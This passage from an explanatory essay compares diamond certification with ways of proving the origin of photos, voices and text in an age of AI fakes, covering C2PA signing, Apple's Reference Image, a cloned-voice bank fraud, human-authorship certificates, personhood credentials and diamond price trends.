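Young and colleagues list Google's Pixel 10, Leica's M11-P, Canon's EOS R1 and R5 Mark II, and the Nikon Z6 III among the devices with C2PA. SoftwareSeni reports that Nikon had not restored its service by early 2026, and that Samsung's Galaxy S25 signs only pictures made or edited with AI. Pageau (2026) reports in *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers* that Sony opened a service called Camera Verify to photographers on December 2, 2026. The service lets them share the results of an authenticity check as a web page, and it covers still images but not video.

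Google and OpenAI also use C2PA for AI-generated content. Adoption among smaller AI companies was low when researchers last measured it. According to Nemecek and colleagues, 18% of the 50 image generators in the 2025 survey mentioned earlier used C2PA-type labels. The share has probably risen since the European marking rules took effect.

A record is of little use to the public if platforms remove or hide it. C2PA acknowledges that its design does not stop someone from deleting the whole manifest. Young and colleagues found that platforms that show records display them very differently. YouTube, for instance, has put the notice "Captured with a camera" in a video's description, where viewers can easily miss it.

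There is no good estimate of how often a record reaches the viewer, but losses at each stage compound. If 20% of photographs start with a record, half of those keep it through editing, and half of the remaining ones keep it when someone uploads them, only 5% of photographs would reach the public with a record.

California is trying to raise that figure. From January 2027, large platforms must keep these records where technically feasible and let users inspect them. Cameras, phones and voice recorders produced from 2028 for sale in the state must have an option to attach the records to what they capture. If a platform recompresses a picture, the hash in the original manifest will no longer match, so the platform would have to sign a new manifest describing its changes, as the newspaper's website did with the flood photograph.

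### Photographs of screens

A signed record can be misleading from its first entry, like the record of a smuggled diamond registered at a mine. A photographer can create such a record by pointing a signing camera at a screen that shows an AI-generated image. The camera took the picture, so the signature and the assertions may all be correct, but the record will make the scene seem real. This requires only a camera and a good monitor, while registering a smuggled diamond requires access to a mine's registration system.

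Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* describes using depth data recorded by the camera to verify that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat screen. This should defeat the simplest version of the trick, which is to photograph an image on a flat screen, but no depth check can detect a staged scene. Only an independent test in which people actively try to fool the camera could show how often the check fails.

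Apple introduced a different system, Reference Image, with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) explains how it works. The camera's sensor generates its own private key at the factory and never releases it. When the owner turns on Reference mode, the sensor signs the raw data before any software can alter the pixels. The phone's security chip adds a signature covering details such as zoom and exposure, and two time limits show when the picture could have been taken.

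The result is what Apple calls a "digital negative," which stays on the phone. If the owner later wants to prove what the camera captured, the phone sends the negative to Apple's servers. The servers check the signatures, confirm that the sensor belongs to that phone, convert the data into a viewable picture and sign it. The owner can edit the normal version, and the signed version will still show whatever the edits removed.

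Young and colleagues pointed out that tampered software can insert a false picture in ordinary devices. Signing at the sensor makes this much harder, but it doesn't prevent someone from photographing a screen. Software developers quickly raised this objection, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Apple also runs a private AI check for data its sensors shouldn't produce, but Gregory notes that the company's technical paper doesn't specify whether the check looks for photographed screens.

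A dealer with a stone on Tracr, the diamond registry, also has a reason to keep its entry, because some buyers and customs officers want to know the stone's origin. Someone spreading an AI-generated image, by contrast, loses nothing by taking a screenshot without the manifest, since most genuine pictures don't have one either.

Signed records therefore work best where the recipient can insist on them. An insurer could require customers to photograph a dented car with the insurer's signing app and refuse any other picture. Everyone with an honest claim could comply, so a missing record would be a reason for suspicion. A customer might still photograph a screen, but the picture would have to pass the depth check and match whatever else the insurer knows about the car. A social network can't impose the same rule without excluding most of the pictures its users want to share.

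### Genuine pictures without a record

If signing becomes common, people will have more reason to doubt genuine pictures that have no signature. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 news pictures are genuine and 300 are AI-generated, and that no fake has a valid signed camera record. If 5% of the genuine pictures have one, 300 of the 965 unsigned pictures are fake, or about 31%. That is barely above the 30% among all 1,000, so a missing record is almost no evidence that a picture is fake. If 90% of the genuine pictures have a record, 300 of the 370 unsigned pictures are fake, or about 81%. Readers would then have good reason to suspect unsigned pictures, including the 70 that are genuine.

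Kaye and Dixon, in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, warn that a missing record can already count against a file. This would most hurt people with older phones or poor internet connections, and those who remove the record for their own safety. Some of them film abuses that a government would like to deny. Gregory works for WITNESS, a human rights group that began building tools for verifiable recording about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. Kodera (2026), in *AI Disinformation Spreading in Ukraine* (in Japanese), reports that broadcasters once hoped C2PA would expose fakes, but now value it more as a way to prove that their own footage is real.

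But signing can put witnesses at risk. Masnick (2026) recounts a scenario from WITNESS in which a filmmaker enters her name, email address and country when she installs her editing software. She later wants to give reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously, but the records her software attaches could reveal who she is. She can protect herself by removing them, but then the footage loses its best technical evidence.

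Apple's system reduces this conflict by putting the same signature on every reference picture, so the signature doesn't identify the phone or its owner. The witness still has to trust Apple's servers with the original data and needs a recent, expensive phone. Reference mode works offline, which helps where the authorities have cut off the internet. The witness needs a connection later, though, to produce the signed picture.

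Archives have a larger problem, because hardly any photographs or recordings made before the 2020s were signed at capture. An archive can scan a print from 1994 and sign the file today. The signature will show that nobody has altered the scan since, but readers must rely on the archive's catalog and reputation for the print's earlier history. The EU allows imports of older diamonds if the owner can show where they were before the ban on Russian stones. Dated evidence can help with old pictures too, since a photograph printed in a 1994 newspaper can't have come from a modern image generator.

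## Vouching for the writer or speaker

A camera can sign a photograph as it records the scene, but a word processor can't record where a novelist's words come from. It registers only the keys she presses, which would be the same if she were copying from a chatbot on another screen. A publisher can sign the finished file, but anyone can retype a paragraph and have the same words without the signature.

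Signing files works even less well for phone calls than for text, because an ordinary call reaches the listener as a stream of compressed sound and leaves no file to check afterward. A phone that signed its audio would sign whatever reached the microphone, including a cloned voice played through a loudspeaker. For both text and speech, checking the person, the channel or the way the work was done is usually more practical.

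### A cloned voice at an Italian bank

In February 2026 the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive. *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (il Giornale, 2026) reports that the message asked for urgent transfers to secure a deal abroad. Someone who sounded like the head of a large law firm's Italian office then phoned the chairman, who knew the lawyer and recognized the voice. Fraudsters had cloned it with AI. Emails that looked like the law firm's supplied the account details, and the finance director sent the money on the chairman's instructions.

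The fraudsters got €95 million, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted other banks and the authorities, who recovered about €53 million. Some €36 million is still missing after passing through foreign accounts into cryptocurrency. (These figures leave about €6 million unexplained. They come from unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment.)

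The real lawyer knew nothing about the deal, so a call to the lawyer's usual number should have stopped the transfers. The fraudsters had initiated the message, the call and the emails, which seemed to confirm one another. Requiring the finance director to call back independently, even when the order comes from the chairman, would have been a better safeguard than careful listening.

### Calling back, code words and authenticated numbers

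In a July 2026 notice, the FBI still suggests listening closely to a caller's tone and word choice, although it concedes that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. This is weak protection, given how often listeners misjudged voices in the tests described earlier. NASA Federal Credit Union's *That Voice on the Phone May Not Be Who You Think* gives customers better advice: hang up and call the person on a number they already know, then try another relative who can check the story if nobody answers. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, also recommends placing the call yourself, and reports that the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints mentioning AI.

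Calling back works because a fraudster can imitate a voice and display a false number, but usually can't answer the real person's phone. The number has to come from an old invoice or the customer's own contacts, because a fraudster could supply one they control. The method fails if the fraudster has persuaded the phone company to move the real person's number to another SIM card.

Phone companies in the United States also authenticate the caller's number, through a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The company where a call starts signs a statement about the caller's right to use the number, and the company that delivers the call checks the signature. At the highest of three levels, the first company vouches that it knows the customer and that the customer has the right to use the number. This makes it harder to fake a call from a bank's number, but a fraudster who legitimately rents a number can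 also get the highest level. Older network equipment may drop the signature, and WhatsApp calls don't use the system.

The FBI (2025) recommends that families agree on a secret word or phrase. A stranger has a 1 in 2,000 chance of guessing a word picked at random from a list of 2,000, but the greater danger is that someone steals it. The person who is asked for money should demand the word and never say it first, because a fraudster who asks "What's our word?" can use the answer on the next call. The same notice warns people never to send anyone a two-factor login code. A thief who gets a relative's code may be able to take over that relative's account and write from their real address.

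### Watching the work instead of reading it

A newspaper can sign an article or publish it on its own website. Readers can then check whether a statement circulating under the paper's name came from the paper, but this doesn't tell them whether a person wrote it.

A drafting history is some evidence that a student composed an essay. If the file grew over three weeks, with false starts and deleted paragraphs, the student has a reasonable answer to an accusation of cheating. Two thousand words pasted in at once look worse, although the student may have written them in another program. A cheat can also retype a chatbot's essay slowly and add some revisions. Replying to an article by the publishing journalist Jane Friedman, the founder of WritersLogic argued that drafts are easy to fake and promoted the company's cryptographic record of the writing process instead. Such a record can reveal later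 tampering, but it can't show where the typist got the words.

An exam supervisor can come closer to confirming who wrote a text by watching students write without phones or chatbots. This works for a two-hour essay but not for a novel. In an oral examination, the teacher asks why the student chose a source or what a sentence means. This tests understanding more than authorship, because students who cheated may have studied the chatbot's essay well enough to answer, and honest students may be too nervous to explain their own work.

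Oral examinations also take time, about 30 hours for a class of 120 at 15 minutes per student. A teacher who examines 24 students at random needs only six hours, and each student who cheated has a one-in-five chance of being examined. Random sampling works better here than on a parcel of diamonds because students who know about it in advance may behave differently.

### What "human-authored" certificates certify

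PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal ‘No AI’ Logo is On* (2026) reports that by March 2026 BBC News had counted at least eight schemes for labeling work as free of AI. Some are badges that anyone can download with little or no checking. Others rely on a signed promise, and a few involve examining the work or the publisher.

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, runs a program that relies on authors' promises. An author who wants to use the program's trademarked logo signs a license for each book, warranting that people wrote the text. The Guild checks who the author is but does not test the book, and its *Human Authored FAQ* explains that the Guild knows of no truly reliable test. Authors need special permission to register more than ten titles a year, and the Guild lists every registered title in a public database.

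The Authenticity Initiative also relies on an author's pledge. Verify My Writing runs the text through the detector Pangram. Books By People audits publishers by reviewing their editorial practices and checking sample titles, according to Rare Book Monthly.

| Certificate | What the certifier checks | Price | If the claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Promises** | | | |
| Human Authored (Authors Guild) | The author's identity, directly or through an outside company | Free for members, $10 a title for others | Loss of the logo, possible suits for breach of contract and trademark infringement |
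| The Authenticity Initiative | The author's social media presence and book listings | $50 a year | Removal and a permanent ban on the pen name |
| **Tests and audits** | | | |
| Verify My Writing | The text, with Pangram | Up to $90 to scan, $10 more for certificates | No seal below a score of 95 out of 100 |
| Books By People | The publisher's practices and samples of its books | A fee from the publisher | No certificate unless the review is satisfactory |

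Tidy's *Is this product 'human-made'?* describes a stricter audit by the Australian company Proudly Human, which checks a book at every stage from manuscript to ebook. Tidy gives no fee for that audit or for the one by Books By People. The publisher Faber has put a "Human Written" stamp on some books without explaining how it defines the term or checks the books.

Definitions of human authorship also differ. The Authors Guild accepts spelling and grammar corrections by AI but not whole sentences rewritten by it. The Guild's *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* explains that its definition originally allowed AI for "brainstorming" and "outlining," but that both words were removed because a detailed AI outline could replace the author's own creativity. Britain's Society of Authors developed its scheme with the Guild and uses the same name. The British scheme also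 relies on a signed declaration, and the Australian Society of Authors' *The latest AI developments* (2026) describes it as free. Unlike the Guild's, however, it permits brainstorming with AI, according to Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*. Authortegrity, a project now on hold, proposed to call a book human-authored if a person had created at least half of it.

Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* objects that certificates based on promises are inherently deceptive, because the public will assume that somebody has checked the book. Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* already made that assumption, telling readers that authors submit their work for third-party verification, when the outside company verifies only their identity.

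The Guild replies that publishing already relies on such promises. Every author who signs a book contract warrants that the work is original, and publishers accept this without checking first. The comparison is only partly fair, because a plagiarized novel can be checked against the book it copied, while a chatbot's paragraph may have no original.

Friedman, in *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, worries less about scammers than about established authors who aren't frank about their use of AI or think their own use is acceptable. An identity check won't deter these authors. After talking with small presses that run manuscripts through Pangram, she had what she calls a hunch that the share of books containing some AI-generated or AI-assisted text was approaching 25 to 50%, particularly in nonfiction.

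The Guild's distrust of detectors is only partly justified. A book gives a detector plenty of text to analyze, although detectors are much less reliable on edited prose, where the Guild sets its limit. The Guild could still use a detector to pick out manuscripts for which it then asks to see drafts, but rejecting a book on the score alone would punish some honest authors.

### A jeweler's word and an author's

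Many small diamonds also reach buyers untested, so buyers rely on a jeweler, who relied on a supplier. The jeweler has a shop, a local reputation and a legal duty to describe the goods truthfully.

A false claim is a bad bargain for the seller when

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *G* is the gain from the lie, *p* is the chance of having to pay for it, and *L* is the cost in damages and lost business. Suppose a jeweler could gain $3,000 by selling a grown diamond as mined, and exposure would cost $100,000. The lie doesn't pay if the chance of exposure is above 3%. An insurer's appraiser or another jeweler may have the stone tested years later, and the growth pattern will still be there.

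An author might gain $1,000 from a false certificate. The Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, whose reply Friedman published in full, speaks of liability in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $200,000, a 0.5% chance of having to pay would cancel the gain. Even a chance that small may be hard to achieve, because the Guild has to learn of the deception and then prove it. A former assistant might talk or a saved chat might surface, but the text alone will seldom be enough proof.

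Lawsuits are also expensive. Rasenberger says one costs at least six figures. By March 2026 more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, all for free because the program was then open only to members. If the Guild had collected $10 for every title, it would have had $50,000, which is not enough for one lawsuit. The Guild can afford to send warning letters and ask retailers to remove books, but it may have to choose its court cases carefully.

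An honest author's word is better evidence of origin than an honest jeweler's. Authors normally know whether their work involved a chatbot, unless an editor or ghostwriter used one without telling them, whereas a dealer can pass on lab-grown diamonds without knowing what they are, as happened in 2012. However, a dishonest author is less likely to be caught than a dishonest jeweler.

None of this deters a seller who has no reputation to lose. An anonymous account that sells AI-generated books can close and reopen under another pen name, much as a stall at a fair can be gone within days. The Fideuram fraudsters had even less to fear, since the only reputations at risk were other people's. Prosecutors in Milan are investigating one foreign national who lives outside Europe.

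### Accounts that belong to distinct people

Websites have long struggled with users who return under new names after a ban. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to limit this without making people identify themselves. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one digital credential. The person could then prove to a website that they hold a valid credential without revealing anything else about themselves.

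Suppose a state issues a credential to everyone with a tax number. It checks the applicant's documents once, and the person's phone stores the credential. When the person joins a forum, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows the credential is valid without revealing which one it is. In a common design, the phone also combines a secret number with the forum's name to produce a pseudonym. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on that forum, so a banned user can't register again with the same credential. The pseudonym would be different on a dating site, and even if the two sites and the state pooled their records, the credential would not link the accounts.

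The proposal relies on AI being unable to appear in person at an office or break well-designed cryptography. It also calls for several issuers, so that no single one can shut a person out. If a forum accepts credentials from four issuers, each person can open four accounts, so someone who wants 1,000 accounts needs credentials from at least 250 people.

Adler and colleagues point to a Person Credential in British Columbia as an existing example. The best-known system is World, formerly Worldcoin, which scans people's irises to check that they haven't already enrolled. It expanded to the United States in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped found World, and three of the proposal's 32 authors worked at OpenAI. However, Adler and colleagues endorse no particular system and stress that credentials need not involve biometrics. World has also offered cryptocurrency to people who enroll.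 In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority barred such payments for iris scans over concerns that they compromised free consent.

Exclusion is a serious objection to these credentials. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, whose posts would then look less trustworthy. Adler and colleagues suggest keeping credentials optional for basic services, but an optional credential can become a practical requirement once most people have one.

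The privacy guarantee covers only the credential. Websites can still track people through their browsers, and a dishonest site could trick users into uploading a passport by pretending that the credential needs renewal. An issuer could also create false credentials for its own purposes. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits and storing as little information as possible.

People may also sell or lend their credentials. Bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, and Adler and colleagues expect similar "authentication farms" if websites allow unlimited accounts per credential. Limiting the number of accounts per credential on each website makes a rented credential less valuable, and short expiry dates force the renter to go back to the owner. But frequent renewal burdens honest users, especially those who find the technology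 difficult. Privacy protections also make rented credentials harder to detect, because an issuer that can't see where people use their credentials can't notice suspicious activity, such as one credential being used on fifty websites in a night.

A verified person can still paste in a chatbot's review or hand the whole account to an AI agent, and the credential will remain valid. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the harm is smaller when the person can't also run hundreds of other accounts to amplify the post. That is a good reason for a forum to limit accounts, but it doesn't help a reader judge whether the account's owner wrote a particular message. Limiting accounts wouldn't have helped Fideuram either, because the impostors could have been verified people too.

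## What happened to diamond prices

Sellers of mined diamonds pay for tests, reports and custody records because buyers will pay more for a stone whose origin they trust. These arrangements have kept mined diamonds more expensive than grown ones, but the prices of both have fallen. The trade price of a one-carat mined diamond has dropped by more than half since the end of 2021, and a grown one now costs a small fraction of the mined price.

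### When buyers can't tell two goods apart

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can collapse when sellers know more than buyers. His main example was used cars, but diamonds work just as well. Suppose buyers would pay $4,000 for a mined diamond and $800 for a grown one. Owners of mined stones won't accept less than $3,000, growers will accept $200, and buyers have no way to test a stone. If 80% of the stones on sale are mined, the average stone is worth

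0.8 × $4,000 + 0.2 × $800 = $3,360

Buyers will pay up to $3,360 for any stone. At that price, owners of mined diamonds get $640 less than an informed buyer would pay, but they still sell. Growers get the same price for a stone that buyers value at $800, so they have a strong incentive to sell more.

Once only half the stones are mined, the average falls to $2,400, and the owners of mined stones, who would accept $3,000, withdraw. Buyers who realize this will pay only $800, because all the remaining stones are grown. With these numbers, the market for mined stones collapses when their share drops below about 69%. Some buyers would still pay $4,000 for a mined stone, but they and the owners can no longer trade.

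The model applies to grown diamonds even though they aren't defective like bad used cars. It only requires that buyers value grown diamonds less than natural ones and know that some of the stones for sale are grown. Buyers who had never heard of grown diamonds would keep paying $4,000 and often get a grown stone instead of a natural one.

### How certification lets two prices form

Now suppose a laboratory tests stones for $50 each and buyers trust its reports. If untested stones sell for $3,360 and a mined stone with a report sells for $4,000, the owner of a mined stone gains $590 after the fee by having it tested. Each mined stone that gets a report leaves the untested group and lowers the average value of the rest. If there were 80 mined stones and 20 lab-grown stones at the start, and half of the mined stones now have reports, the average untested stone is worth about $2,930. The owners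 of the remaining mined stones won't accept that price, so they have to get reports too.

Sellers of mined diamonds gain by proving their origin, because mined stones sell for more. Eventually every mined stone has a report, and buyers assume that any stone without one is lab-grown. Economists call this process unraveling, and it doesn't require a disclosure law.

Unraveling, in which buyers take a missing report as a sign that a diamond is lab-grown, depends on conditions that the diamond trade only partly meets. The report has to belong to the stone, but forgers have engraved genuine report numbers on lab-grown diamonds. The test must also cost less than it adds to the price, which it often doesn't for melee (small diamonds). And shoppers who don't know that lab-grown diamonds exist won't see a missing report as a warning. Disclosure rules mostly help those shoppers.

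### One-carat prices since 2016

Published diamond prices can differ widely for the same kind of stone. Rapaport's *Diamond Price Statistics Annual Report 2025* (2026) contains two trade price series for mined diamonds. The first, the list price, is Rapaport's own opinion of a high cash asking price, and dealers usually trade well below it. The second, the asking price, averages the cheapest tenth of the stones dealers offer on Rapaport's trading platform in each of 25 quality categories. Both series cover round stones of D to H color with few or no flaws visible under magnification.

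Figures for grown stones are patchier. JCK's *Lab-Grown Diamond Prices* mentions a grower who priced diamonds 55% below Rapaport's list in 2017, which would be about $5,000 for one carat. Fortune (2023) put the discount to mined stones at about 20% around 2018 and 80% in 2023, without specifying a size. The Jerusalem Post's *Lab-grown diamond prices plunge 96% as global production surges* gives average retail prices for 2026 of $792 for a one-carat grown diamond and $4,661 for a mined one, citing the analytics firm Tenoris.

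| End of year | Mined, 1 carat, trade list price | Mined, 1 carat, trade asking price | Grown stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $11,150 | – | – |
| 2017 | $11,020 | – | 55% below list (one grower) |
| 2018 | $11,100 | – | About 20% below mined |
| 2019 | $10,920 | – | – |
| 2020 | $10,620 | $7,195 | – |
| 2021 | $11,820 | $8,444 | – |
| 2022 | $12,300 | $7,537 | – |
| 2023 | $10,610 | $5,981 | About 80% below mined |
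| 2024 | $8,730 | $4,600 | – |
| 2025 | $8,010 | $4,146 | – |
| September 2026 | – | $3,898 | 83% below mined (retail, 2026 average) |

Between the end of 2021 and the end of 2025, the list price of mined diamonds fell 32% and the asking price fell 51%. The asking price fell further because dealers increased their discount from the list price from 29% to 48%. Quoting only the list price therefore understates the fall. Over ten years, the list price dropped 29% while American consumer prices rose 37%, so it lost nearly half its purchasing power.

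### Checking the 51% and 96% falls

The September 2026 figure in the table comes from Randall (2026), *Diamonds may not be forever, at least in value terms*, which compares it with $8,007 in September 2021 and reports a fall of 51% from the "post-pandemic peak." The percentage is correct for those dates, but September 2021 wasn't the peak. The fall is 54% from the end of 2021 and 46% from the end of 2020, before most of the boom.

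Diamond World's *Diamond Market Splits as Mid-Tier Natural Stones Face Pressure* (2026) puts wholesale prices only 30 to 40% below their 2021 peaks. Asking prices for one-carat stones fell further, but list prices fell by about that much, and a figure that included larger stones would also show a smaller fall.

The 96% figure for grown diamonds is less reliable. The Jerusalem Post, citing an investigation by the product-review site Wirecutter, reports that the average wholesale price of a one-carat grown stone has fallen 96% since 2020, to less than $1,000. A 96% fall to just under $1,000 would mean a 2020 price of nearly $25,000, more than three times what dealers asked for a mined stone. Either the current wholesale price is far below $1,000 or the percentage is wrong.

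The percentage probably comes from an index by the analyst Edahn Golan. INSTORE's *The Q2 2026 LGD Wholesale Price List* (2026) reports that the index had fallen 96% by the second quarter of 2026, but from July 2018, not 2020. The index also covers many sizes, not just one carat. A 96% fall since 2018 is believable. It would bring the grower's 2017 price of about $5,000 down to about $200 a carat. JCK's *Lab-Grown Diamond Wholesale Prices Are in Freefall; Retail Margins May Be Next* (2026) gives Golan's early 2026 price for a high-quality three-carat diamond as $126 a carat, or $378 for the stone.

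The fall since 2020 was probably smaller. Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025 that lab-grown stones had lost 74% of their 2020 price, and Golan's index fell another 26% during 2025. Together these figures imply a fall of about 81% by the end of 2025, and somewhat more by mid-2026. This estimate is rough because the two figures may cover different stones or stages of the trade.

Golan's figures are consistent with each other. *Lab-Grown Diamond Wholesale Prices Decline Further in 2025* (Singla, 2025) reports that his list uses Mumbai prices for stones with IGI reports, and that those prices fell 8.9% in the first quarter of 2025 and 6.7% in the second. INSTORE's *Wholesale Lab-Grown Diamond Prices Drop 9% in Q3* (2025) gives the third-quarter fall as 9%. Together, the three declines compound to about 23%, which leaves a plausible 4% for the fourth quarter.

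### Larger stones lost less

The fall in mined prices was steepest for small stones. These are Rapaport's asking prices per carat:

| Size | End of 2021 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 carats | $2,994 | $1,244 | −58% |
| 1 carat | $8,444 | $4,146 | −51% |
| 3 carats | $25,539 | $18,208 | −29% |
| 5 carats | $45,749 | $35,120 | −23% |

Price declines also varied with quality. Over the same four years, the asking price of a one-carat stone of H color and VS2 clarity, a sensible choice for an engagement ring, fell 63%. The asking price of a flawless D-color stone of the same size fell 36%.

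Rapaport's explanation is that buyers of fine stones of two carats and above don't consider grown diamonds a worthy alternative. This is probably because people who spend $50,000 on a mined diamond are paying for its rarity, which a cheaper stone of the same size can't provide. Size can't be the reason, since IDEX's *Growers Capture Just 3% of Lab Grown Market* puts the average center stone in a grown-diamond engagement ring at 2.26 carats in 2025.

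That preference may not last. A large diamond used to be a sign of wealth, but strangers can't tell by looking whether a stone was mined. SBS News' *Welcome to the era of the 'very affordable' diamond* (2026) describes ring owners asking on social media whether their diamonds look too big. So far, though, the prices of large mined stones have held up. The asking price for three-carat stones hardly changed in 2025.

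### De Beers and the signs of stabilization

IDEX's *Are Diamond Prices Really Rising?* reports that in the first half of 2026 the average price of De Beers's rough diamonds fell 32% from a year earlier, to $105 a carat, but the company's price index fell only 16%.

The gap is most likely due to a change in the mix of stones sold. An average price is revenue divided by carats. A company that sells one carat at $200 and one at $100 has an average of $150. If it sells one at $200 and three at $100 the next year, the average drops to $125 although neither price has changed. A price index is meant to avoid this by comparing similar stones. If similar stones became 16% cheaper, that alone would have lowered De Beers's average from about $154 to $130. Selling a larger share of small or low-quality stones could account for the rest of the drop, to $105. The index is therefore a better measure of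 what happened to prices than the average, which better reflects what De Beers earned per carat. The company sold 13% more carats but took in about 23% less revenue.

In September 2026 De Beers's chief executive, Al Cook, said that prices had stabilized and begun to grow because demand was rising and supply was falling by more than 10%. The company's index partly supports his claim about prices. It rose 1% in the second quarter, to 69, but had been at 83 a year earlier and at 100 in December 2006. His supply figure is harder to support, because world output fell about 8% in 2025 and De Beers's own production rose 46% in the first half of 2026. However, the company announced in July that it would halt its large Venetia mine in South Africa for more than two years.

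Polished diamond prices have also shown signs of recovery. Rapaport's *Diamond Prices See Best Month Since Before Tariffs* (2026) reports that the one-carat asking price held steady in July after 13 months of decline, though Randall and Diamond World both give this as the August result. The price then rose 0.5% in August, its first increase in 15 months, according to Rapaport's *Diamond Price Recovery Broadens Further in August* (2026). Half-carat stones gained 2.5%, a modest rise after a 26% loss in 2025. IDEX's September data still showed more price cuts than increases, especially for stones between 0.70 and 1.99 carats.

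Grown diamond prices may also be near a floor. JCK (2026) reports that Golan's wholesale index fell 13% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, after falling 26% during 2025, and that the price of one-carat stones rose 1%. Some Chinese growers have raised the price of uncut stones by at least 30%, which Golan attributes to consolidation among growers, not to stronger demand. Unsold stock could push prices down again. American jewelers' inventories of grown diamonds have risen from under 10% of sales in 2020 to nearly 50%, and much of this stock is on loan from dealers, so jewelers can return it.

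### Lightbox

De Beers also tried selling grown diamonds, launching its Lightbox brand in 2018 at a fixed $800 a carat, so a two-carat stone cost twice as much as a one-carat stone. Mined diamonds cost more per carat as they get larger, because large crystals are rare underground. On Rapaport's list at the end of 2025, a two-carat mined stone cost 2.4 times as much per carat as a one-carat stone, or nearly five times as much in total. Pricing in proportion to weight suits a factory product, and it let De Beers present grown diamonds as affordable jewelry rather than as a cheaper version of the mined stones it also sold.

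Lightbox's price was far below the roughly $5,000 a grower had asked a year earlier, but market prices soon fell below it. Fortune (2024) reported that De Beers would give up the business because wholesale prices had fallen below what Lightbox could match. In May 2025 De Beers announced it would close the brand.

Lightbox was right about the direction of the market. In 2026, a one-carat grown diamond sells for an average of $792 at American retailers, almost exactly what Lightbox charged in 2018. But De Beers couldn't control a product that anyone with a reactor can make, and Lightbox's low price didn't stop grown stones from replacing mined ones in engagement rings.

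### Why grown diamonds became so cheap

Production of jewelry-quality lab-grown diamonds grew about tenfold, from some 6 million carats in 2020 to more than 60 million in 2025. Golan estimates 2025 production at 69.4 million carats, about 70% of the weight that mines produced. IDEX's *Capturing Value from an $11 Lab Grown Carat* cites an estimate of more than 14,000 CVD reactors in India, twice as many as three years earlier.

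Growing a carat of rough diamond cost an average of $10.85 in 2025. That carat was worth about $16, compared with about $93 for mined rough. Cutting and polishing a lab-grown diamond now cost more than the uncut stone is worth. Many companies grow interchangeable diamonds, so if one charges much more than its costs, others can undercut it. Mining companies can't respond to high prices in the same way, because they need a deposit to mine.

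Grown-diamond prices fell while demand stayed strong. Ordinary theory predicts this when supply grows faster than demand and production gets cheaper, although Golan told JCK that it defies the usual expectations about supply and demand. American retailers sold 25% more pieces of grown-diamond jewelry in 2025, and growers could easily supply the stones.

Shoppers haven't received the whole saving. Consumers spent $23.8 billion on grown-diamond jewelry in 2025, of which $12.4 billion was for the stones. Polished output was worth only $2.4 billion, and dealers and retailers added the other $10 billion or so. Another analyst, Paul Zimnisky, thinks retail markups are too high to last, although they barely changed between 2025 and 2026.

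### Why mined diamonds fell too

The personal-finance site Money attributes most of the fall in diamond prices to the surge in lab-grown production. The shift in engagement rings makes that plausible. Grown stones accounted for 53% of the diamond engagement rings that American specialty jewelers sold in 2025, but 27% of the revenue from those rings. The average grown-diamond ring cost $2,448, which implies an average of about $7,500 for mined-diamond rings. Randall cites a survey by the wedding company The Knot in which the share of grown stones was 61%, up from about 18% in 2020.

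The pattern of price falls is also consistent with competition from grown stones. Mined stones lost the most value in ordinary qualities of one carat or less, where grown stones compete most directly. Very small mined diamonds, up to 0.17 carats, held their value for years while grown stones were less common in those sizes, then fell sharply in late 2025 as grown stones spread. The timing is weaker evidence because the United States also raised its tariff on goods from India, the main cutting center, to 50% that year.

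Substitution can't fully explain the fall in prices, though. Asking prices for one-carat mined stones rose 17% in 2021, when grown diamonds were already gaining market share, so part of the later fall was the end of a boom. Demand in China then collapsed. Rapaport describes the country's diamond imports as near zero in 2025 and blames this, along with grown stones, for record stocks of diamonds between 0.30 and 0.69 carats. The half-carat price alone is therefore poor evidence of substitution.

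Mining companies and cutters also kept producing after demand weakened. De Beers began 2024 with $2 billion of unsold diamonds. In early 2025 Indian cutters imported large amounts of rough diamonds, and the American tariffs then left them with too many polished stones. Because so many things changed at once, these figures can't show how much of the fall each one caused. Substitution is probably the largest cause for one-carat stones, because it continued throughout the decline and mainly affected the engagement rings that use them. For half-carat stones, China may have mattered as much.

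### Two prices, both lower

Certification explains why lab-grown and mined diamonds have separate prices. If buyers had no reliable way to learn a stone's origin, a grower would have no reason to sell for 83% less than a mined diamond. The size of the gap depends on other things, mainly the cost of growing diamonds and how many people care where theirs came from. The tests were already good in 2018, when the discount was only about 20%.

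No grading report could have stopped growers from building more reactors or persuaded a couple to spend $4,661 on a natural diamond instead of $792 on a lab-grown one. Similarly, a certificate of human authorship could let books written by people have their own price, but it wouldn't make readers willing to pay it.

Certification may have sped up the shift to lab-grown diamonds. A report on a lab-grown stone shows the buyer that it is a diamond and not moissanite, and for years the leading laboratories graded lab-grown and natural diamonds on the same scale. A shopper could compare reports and find a lab-grown stone with the same color and clarity as a natural one at a fraction of the price.

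Knowing a diamond's true origin also doesn't protect a buyer from falling prices. Farshid Roshanravan, a New York dealer, told JCK about a client who paid a major retailer $25,000 for a five-carat grown-diamond ring in the early 2020s. Roshanravan had to explain to the client that only the mounting had any resale value. At the early 2026 wholesale rate for three-carat stones, five carats of grown diamond would cost about $630.

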